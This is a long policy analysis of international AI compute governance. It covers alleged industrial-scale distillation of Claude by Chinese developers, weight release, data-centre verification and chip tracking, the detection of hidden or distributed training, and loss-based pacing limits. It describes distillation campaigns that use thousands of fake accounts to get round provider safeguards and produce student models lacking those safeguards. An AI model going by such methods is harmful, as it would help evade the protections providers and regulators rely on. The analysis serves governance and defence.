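The totals cover different periods, so they cannot be used to compare the campaigns' intensity. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The counts are also a poor measure of how much any model improved, because a single coding task can take many exchanges and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

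Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. If so, anyone who tests their models through the companies' online services may partly be testing Claude. Evaluators who want to measure the open-weight gap should download the weights and run the models themselves.

The US government endorsed the main accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six developers and describe distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

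Parts of the agencies' case are imprecise. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek says the web pages it collected for pretraining contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that it did not deliberately add such data in the final phase of pretraining. That denial covers only one stage of training for one model, and it does not address the later allegations.

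Chinese commentators treat distillation as normal practice. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian called Anthropic's allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of harvested Claude conversations. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

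American companies disagree about distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a July letter from Nvidia's chief executive, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, which asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a standard technique, with unauthorised data collection. In August, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and stressed that it had used distillation throughout training. A Chinese lawyer, also cited in Caixin Global, explains the lack of lawsuits by noting that neither Chinese nor US law clearly defines distillation. A treaty banning the practice would first need to define it.

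Washington has mostly responded with advice. In April the White House promised to share information and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable, and in June a presidential memorandum told agencies to work with companies on protection. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October it had still not blacklisted any over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In terms of the deterrence condition, detection now seems fairly likely, but a company that is caught loses almost nothing.

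### Why a limit on large runs misses this

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights when they publish them. Even if a government orders a website to delete the file, it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train it further, which Guo and colleagues warn could undo a public model's safety protections.

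Distillation removes protections in another way. Anthropic reports that a student model trained on Claude's outputs does not inherit its safeguards. It also finds that the student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that barely mention those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 is built, took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and the Qwen base model took about 3.5×10^24. Together with the distillation, the total is still only about 7×10^24, so the treaty's inspectors would have had no reason to look at any step.

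Drafters could try to count inherited compute, so that a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 operations would also be treated as a 10^26 model. This would catch deliberate copying from the largest models. But DeepSeek's experience shows that chatbot answers are now common on the web, so almost every new model would inherit compute from some frontier model if the rule counted accidental exposure. Exempting accidental exposure would let a company claim that it had picked up the answers that way.

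### What still needs a lot of compute

Serving a model to many people takes a great deal of computing. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. If they all went through a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, one day's traffic would take about 3×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining the model did. It would keep about 86,000 H100s busy. Hosting companies reuse some calculations, which lowers the figure, but an operation of that size is still hard to hide.

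A few copies are much easier to hide. DeepSeek-V3 fits on a single eight-chip server when its parameters are compressed to half a byte each. Inspectors would probably not notice a small group asking one copy for help with one pathogen.

Building a model that surpasses the current best also remains expensive. The student models in both 2025 experiments scored below their teachers, and a developer that wants to go further has to pay for its own research. Distillation helps indirectly because the compute it saves can go into that research. Access to a strong model also helps. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study new model designs, which goes beyond copying its answers.

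### The case for publishing weights

Open models let people use AI without a large company's permission or a network connection. Mozilla's examples include speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no signal. Open models also cost less, which forces companies selling closed models to compete on price. In July, American companies including Nvidia, Palantir and Meta warned that premature restrictions would weaken competition and send users to Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

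Outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues published their model, data and code, so anyone can check their result, whereas METR's readers have to trust redacted reports about Anthropic. Most open-weight developers disclose less. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data.

Another benefit of open models is that nobody can withdraw them. During the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, customers could only wait or switch. The same permanence makes a dangerous open model hard to deal with.

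Many of these benefits come from models far below the frontier, so a rule covering only the most capable weights would not affect the Māori and cassava models. The argument about competition is harder to accommodate because only an open model close to the frontier puts much pressure on the leading companies.

### The options and their costs

Model providers can verify customers' identities, limit their use and block suspicious requests. Anthropic does all three, and now shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training other models. The company reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model with weaker safeguards. The defence worked, but it shifted the copying to the least protected provider, so a treaty would need a common standard.

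Per-account limits do little to stop someone with thousands of accounts. At 100 exchanges a day each, the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba could collect 800,000 samples in under eight hours. Uren describes a grey market that supplies fake identity documents and recruits people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Ordinary Chinese users pay for much of this market, and resellers sell logs of their conversations to AI developers. These users may only want help with homework, so nothing about their requests looks suspicious.

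Stricter checks reduce privacy and convenience for honest customers. The US agencies also advise companies to subtly worsen their answers to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why, which could cause harm in medicine or engineering.

States could restrict the release of weights by requiring tests or a delay before publication. If a treaty made developers wait until closed models had offered the same capability for a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out about ten months later than it did, and defenders could have used that time to prepare. The rule would need China's support, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. If a model's weights leaked, the delay would end for that model.

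Xinhua reported that the White House's August framework for testing models before release covers only closed American models, although open ones could be reviewed later if their capabilities jump. Exempting open models is defensible while they trail closed models that have already been tested. But a closed model may have passed because of safeguards that users could remove from an open one. And if the tests missed a problem, a company can withdraw a closed model but not open weights that people have already downloaded. According to Mozilla, the US government also considered banning open weights but decided against it. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, questions whether anyone could implement such a ban.

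**Limiting post-training.** A treaty could cap the compute that developers use to modify existing models, as one draft text does. This could restrain the large reinforcement learning runs that improve frontier models, but it would not stop distillation unless the cap were impractically low. To prohibit s1, states would have to ban a training run that takes seven hours on one H100, and distinguish it from similar work such as a hospital adapting a model to read scans.

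Governments can assume that a capability will become public and prepare before it does. In cybersecurity, open models lag closed ones by six or seven months, so companies with early access to a closed model have about that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar skill. This approach requires no inspectors and no agreement with China. It works poorly for biology, where defences take much longer to prepare, so restrictions on release are easiest to justify there.

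### Would slowing American companies slow the copiers?

The AI Futures Project uses distillation as an argument for the United States acting alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. *America First*, an essay from August, also discusses whether the United States could pace AI by itself, since no other country can produce a frontier model.

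Whether a US slowdown would work depends on how fast Chinese companies would advance with nothing new to copy. Suppose they are three months behind and would move at half the American pace on their own. If US companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies could catch up with existing models in about three months, then make 4.5 months' worth of progress in the other nine. The pause would have slowed them considerably, to 7.5 months of progress instead of 12, but they would end the year 4.5 months ahead of US companies. If US companies only halved their pace, Chinese companies would draw level after six months but would not overtake them.

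The claim is therefore sound for a moderate slowdown and risky for a long pause, unless Chinese companies can do very little alone. The US agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese strategy, which suggests that Chinese companies would progress slowly without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also gives copying a large role, and suggests that copying and smuggled chips could keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five. However, DeepSeek developed and published a method for training R1 to reason, and other developers have since learned from it. Nobody has directly observed how fast Chinese companies progress without American models, because they have had access to those models throughout. Anthropic, which wants Washington to stop distillation and tighten chip controls to widen the US lead, also has a commercial interest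 in how dependent Chinese companies are judged to be.

The type of slowdown matters as well. Chinese companies can distil only the models they can access, so holding back a release slows them even if American research continues. Some of Lifland and colleagues' proposals would have the opposite effect. One would make companies spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results of that safety work. US companies would have less compute for building stronger models, but copiers would have more conversations to collect and more research to read.

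## Checking known data centres and finding hidden ones

To enforce a compute limit, inspectors have to check that known data centres do only what the agreement allows, and find any hidden ones. Researchers have plausible designs for checking known sites, although most still need development. Finding hidden sites gets harder each year, because a given capability takes less compute, which fits into a smaller building.

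### What inspectors can learn at a known site

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe how international inspectors could visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The inspectors would not have to see any code or models. But cameras cannot show what a chip is computing, so enforcing a rule about training requires other evidence.

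Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how to get that evidence from sites that run thousands of chips for months. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three of the layers are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could log traces of what each chip does. Some versions are already common because they also protect against hackers.
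- Network taps, which both sides have vetted, would intercept the data that chips exchange. Software would then look for discrepancies with the work the operator declared.
- Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computation the site had done.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several would cover each other's weaknesses. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, fewer than 3% would escape all three. But in practice the layers would share some parts. Taps and sensors may both depend on the same secure computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers would weaken both.

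Inspectors could also limit what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when many of them train one model. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

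### Accounting for chip-hours

One way to combine the evidence is what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can confirm how the operator used 6.8 million of them. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the other 400,000 chip-hours amount to about 6×10^23 FLOP. That is too little to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP on a single training run. But after two months at the same rate, the unexplained computation would exceed the limit, so the inspectors would need to account for more of the hours or show that they did not all go into one run.

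The register also has to be true. Inspectors can test it by rerunning a random sample of the declared work, but companies will not hand their code and data to a foreign government. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this problem:

1. As the site works, its hardware turns the code, data and model into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment reveals nothing about the material, but the operator cannot later substitute different material without producing a different string.
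2. The inspectors receive only the commitments and choose which parts of the work to check.
3. The company loads the real material for those parts into a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and secure. Neither government can see the data inside.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, run the agreed checks, and report only the results.

The sample of work that inspectors rerun can be small. If the operator divides its work into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. Rerunning those 60 takes 0.6% of the original compute. If the operator falsifies only 0.5%, the inspectors need about 600 segments for the same chance of finding one, or 6% of the compute.

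These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a dishonest operator might design code and data to pass the test. Honest work can also fail the test if two chips round numbers differently, so inspectors must decide how closely the results must match.

### What is ready and what is not

The methods differ widely in how soon states could use them:

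| Method | State of development | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | How many chips there are, and that they stay in place |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now, but effectiveness is uncertain | What staff know and are willing to say |
| Existing confidential computing | On some leading chips, but perhaps not secure enough against a state | Only results both sides have agreed to release |
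| New security features in chips | Several years until enough chips have them | Confidential logs of each chip's activity |
| Network taps | Need design, manufacture and testing | Whether traffic matches the declared work |
| Power sensors and reruns | Need better analysis and a neutral data centre | Total use, and whether sampled work is genuine |

New chip features take longest, partly because they are hard to trust. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American manufacturer's claim that a security feature had no hidden function, and vice versa. Devices separate from the chip can be much simpler, and the two governments could make them together using older manufacturing methods.

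Harack and colleagues think that focused work might produce and deploy some of those devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, to take up to two years to develop and test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive design that monitors a whole cluster at its connection to the outside world, rather than each chip or server. It would supply raw evidence of what the cluster did, which other tools would still have to analyse.

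*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a small group of engineers was building technology to verify AI workloads. It was still not ready to deploy on 1 December, when David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). David concludes that a pause on training at that point would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to turn back on.

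States could therefore verify a crude agreement, such as a shutdown, now and a more precise one later. It's easy to check that a data centre has no power, but keeping it off also cuts off the hospitals, businesses and ordinary users that its chips serve. Better verification tools would let states comply while keeping more of these services running. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of a shutdown needs such tools, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring.

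### Three tasks, and the point at which each fails

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory examine how well verification would work as dangerous capabilities take less compute. They divide enforcement into three tasks and look for the *enforcement breaking point* of each: the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as facility size, at which a policy stops being effective.

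| Task | What counts as success | What a lower threshold changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse of monitored chips | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Inspectors must monitor more facilities |
| Track new chips | All new chips in scope go to monitored facilities | Small thefts matter more |
| Detect hidden capacity | Inspectors find every existing facility above the threshold | Facilities look more like ordinary buildings |

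Koopmanschap and Barten expect checking known data centres to remain feasible at any threshold. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so it does not matter how few chips a violation takes. If the monitoring leaves doubt, the authorities can cut the power to the whole building. Costs would still rise as the threshold falls, because it would cover more facilities and more actors would be able to break the rules.

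New chips are currently easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, states could halt production at a few factories. If the threshold were low enough, secret factories might eventually be able to make adequate chips, but they would be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

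These conclusions cover only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. For example, a government that depends on its data centres may refuse to let anyone switch them off, and chip-making countries would lose a lot of money if production stopped. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, and they leave out consumer graphics cards, which may be able to do some of the same work.

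Detection fails first because inspectors looking for hidden chips don't know which building to visit, whereas the other two tasks concern chips that the authorities already know about. If states track every new chip, they need to search only for chips made before tracking started, but the number of those grows until tracking starts. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on controlling monitored chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones.

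### Chip tracking in practice

The United States already has a reason to track chips, because smugglers move them to China in breach of its export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the smuggling as large-scale and examines how well location checks could help enforce the controls.

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km. Servers in several places can narrow the area. The method reveals roughly where the chip is without revealing what it is doing, which helps companies protect their secrets. Its main weakness is the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart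 warn that someone who extracted the key could give a false location, so chips would need better protection against tampering.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require safeguards against the diversion of exported advanced AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including location signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits are too predictable, because an operator who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and requiring random or short-notice visits would address it.

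The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment. Congress was considering including the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

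The act would provide only part of what a treaty needs. It covers only chips outside the United States, so Washington would get information about those but Beijing would get none about chips in Texas. A treaty would also have to provide for tracking China's own AI chips on the same terms, including the Ascend chips in Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

### How much compute outsiders have found

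Koopmanschap and Barten take their evidence on hidden capacity from Epoch AI. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It had traced only about 15% to the facilities that housed them.

Most of the remaining 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to other owners. According to its *FAQ*, the other owners include dozens of smaller cloud providers and companies that run computing projects for governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

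The limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a month. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which a government trying to cheat might well use.

The 15% figure dates from November 2025, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, according to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Coverage nearly tripled in ten months because researchers looked at more sites, so the original 15% reflected how much work they had done more than how much they could find. An intelligence agency could presumably do better.

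Epoch AI's researchers begin with news reports and satellite images, then study building permits and company documents. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from its power and the type of chip. The method works in China as well as in countries that publish permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site has 170 MW of computing equipment, with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s.

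However, Horinger is an openly acknowledged data centre, and the other sites in the database are also large, with the smallest drawing somewhat less than 50 MW. Finding 44% of the world's compute in buildings of this size provides little evidence about sites a tenth as large.

### Which signals fade with size

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is what makes the building stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes:

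| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What has a similar appearance or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A very large number of commercial buildings |

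A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower on such a small building is worth investigating. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site no longer needs cooling towers, and at 100 it uses a kind of cooling equipment found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

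Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but this works better for large sites than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses have similar power use.

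The number of candidate sites matters because every test will wrongly flag some innocent ones. If a test flags 1% of innocent sites, searching 1,000 sites produces about 10 false leads, which inspectors could follow up in a year, but searching a million produces about 10,000. Each visit also uses up political goodwill, even under managed access rules that protect the owner's secrets.

Human sources weaken as well. A small site has fewer employees who might talk, and leaves fewer sales records, permits and company documents.

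Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state hides a facility, they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on a single open-source analysis, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, since a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might reveal smaller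 facilities. They are least certain about deliberate concealment, which open research has hardly studied.

Hidden sites will also become harder to detect as chips improve, because detection relies on heat and power use, and newer chips do more computation for the same power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing equipment at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, whereas the Huawei equipment at Horinger, China, uses 2.1 kW. At those rates, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 8 MW with Abilene's hardware and 21 MW with Huawei's. The same satellite could therefore detect a Chinese site but miss an American one with equal computing capacity.

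### What a site of each size could train

To judge whether a missed facility matters, inspectors need to convert chips into FLOP. If each H100 does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, N chips running for t seconds perform

N × t × 4×10^14 FLOP.

| H100s | In 30 days | In one year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 1.3×10^27 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | 29 days |
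| 1,000 | 10^24 | 1.3×10^25 | 290 days |
| 100 | 10^23 | 1.3×10^24 | 8 years |

A site at the edge of reliable detection can reach the EU's threshold in a month and California's in about 290 days. A site with 100 chips, which satellites have almost no chance of recognising, needs about 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Strict limits are therefore harder to enforce than loose ones. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a specific size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to exceed the 10^27 limit, so inspectors enforcing it could concentrate on much larger facilities. A site with 1,000 chips would need only a month to exceed the 10^24 limit.

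A loose limit becomes harder to enforce if states want to keep preventing the same capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute it requires. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, a developer who wanted it within 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s, enough to make a site fairly conspicuous. If the requirement fell threefold a year, 10,000 chips would be enough after about 13 months, and 1,000 after just over three years. At the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same reductions would take eight months and just under two years. At either rate, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would arrive after the period when satellites were best able to find such sites.

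### Training over many sites

Developers can train one model across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own large clusters from communities that train models over the internet without central control.

Linking large clusters is technically feasible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 American sites and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. The links would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. This makes detection little harder, because even the smallest site in the example has 300 MW. But inspectors have to add up the compute a company uses at all its sites, since each site could stay below a limit that the whole run exceeds.

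Training over ordinary internet connections is growing quickly from a small base. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run to date. Participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8×10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is about 1/200 of California's threshold, and 100 H100s in one place could do the same training in under five months.

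Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the compute used in decentralized training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It finds no technical barrier to reaching frontier scale, but suggests that volunteer and commercial networks are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, is more worried. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman estimates that a wealthy developer determined to break the rules could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without using any cluster large enough for the proposed registration rules to cover. Epoch AI's doubt about gathering chips applies less here, since this developer would buy its own.

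The estimate is much more reliable for small runs than for large ones. Rahman's simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel to as many as 250 times that number. It also assumes the developer has all the training data it needs. Even on these assumptions, dispersal wastes compute at the top of the range. By Rahman's figures, a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than an efficient run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in one data centre, and the hardware would cost billions of dollars.

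Rahman recommends four countermeasures: a chip registry with location checks, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The memory rule would raise the cost of a dispersed 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half. Rahman expects the registry and whistleblower programmes to work well against companies but less well against states, which can control their own records and punish whistleblowers.

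Whistleblowers are especially useful for exposing dispersed projects, which need more staff to buy, install and maintain their equipment. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of exposure and a team of 300 has a 95% chance. The figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, but they show why spreading a project out makes its own staff more likely to expose it, even though it is harder to see from above.

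A chip registry would help most if it started before an agreement took effect. Training spread across many sites takes more chips than training at one site, so a developer would struggle to gather enough unregistered chips if most were on record. But many chips already in use cannot support secure location checks, and developers can mix old and new hardware in the same training run. Until those older chips wear out, inspectors will have to find them through sales records, informants and visits.

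## Limits on something other than training compute

A FLOP threshold covers fewer capable models each year as algorithms improve. Two proposals from November 2026 would set limits that do not depend on the size of a training run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. The AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable.

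### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at each point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. If a better model raises the second probability to 30%, the average falls to 0.71. Perplexity, another way to express the same result, is e raised to the power of the average loss. For the first model it is about 2.2, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

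OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level. The middle column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
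| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason effectively in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Make major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at that level but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss would therefore limit general ability but leave a lot of room for unexpected specific abilities.

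### How a loss limit would work

Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wants a concrete condition for lifting the limit, such as having a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Once that condition was met, developers would set the next limit.

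Suppose the first limit is a loss of 0.70. A developer can forecast the final loss of a large run from smaller ones and measure the loss during training. If a run were heading below 0.70, the developer could shorten it. The number of operations would not matter, so a method that reached 0.70 with a tenth of the compute would come under the same limit.

Such a limit could take effect soon. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that a measurement artefact affects the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI accepts that its test set is small.

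OpenAI's leaders presented the publication as a serious step towards pacing. Sam Altman called it the company's most important in a while and hoped that the field would agree on common limits. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. But according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, and each company would measure itself on its own private code.

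### Gains that loss does not show

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in the same post that disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had used. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

The most important is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures behind this objection. The table adds scores from Epoch AI, whose public index uses a similar scale:

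| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024 version of 3.5) | Similar | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

A loss limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and 9 points higher on Epoch AI's. The two indices never differ by more than about two points here, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's scoring.

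A longer comparison gives the same result. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

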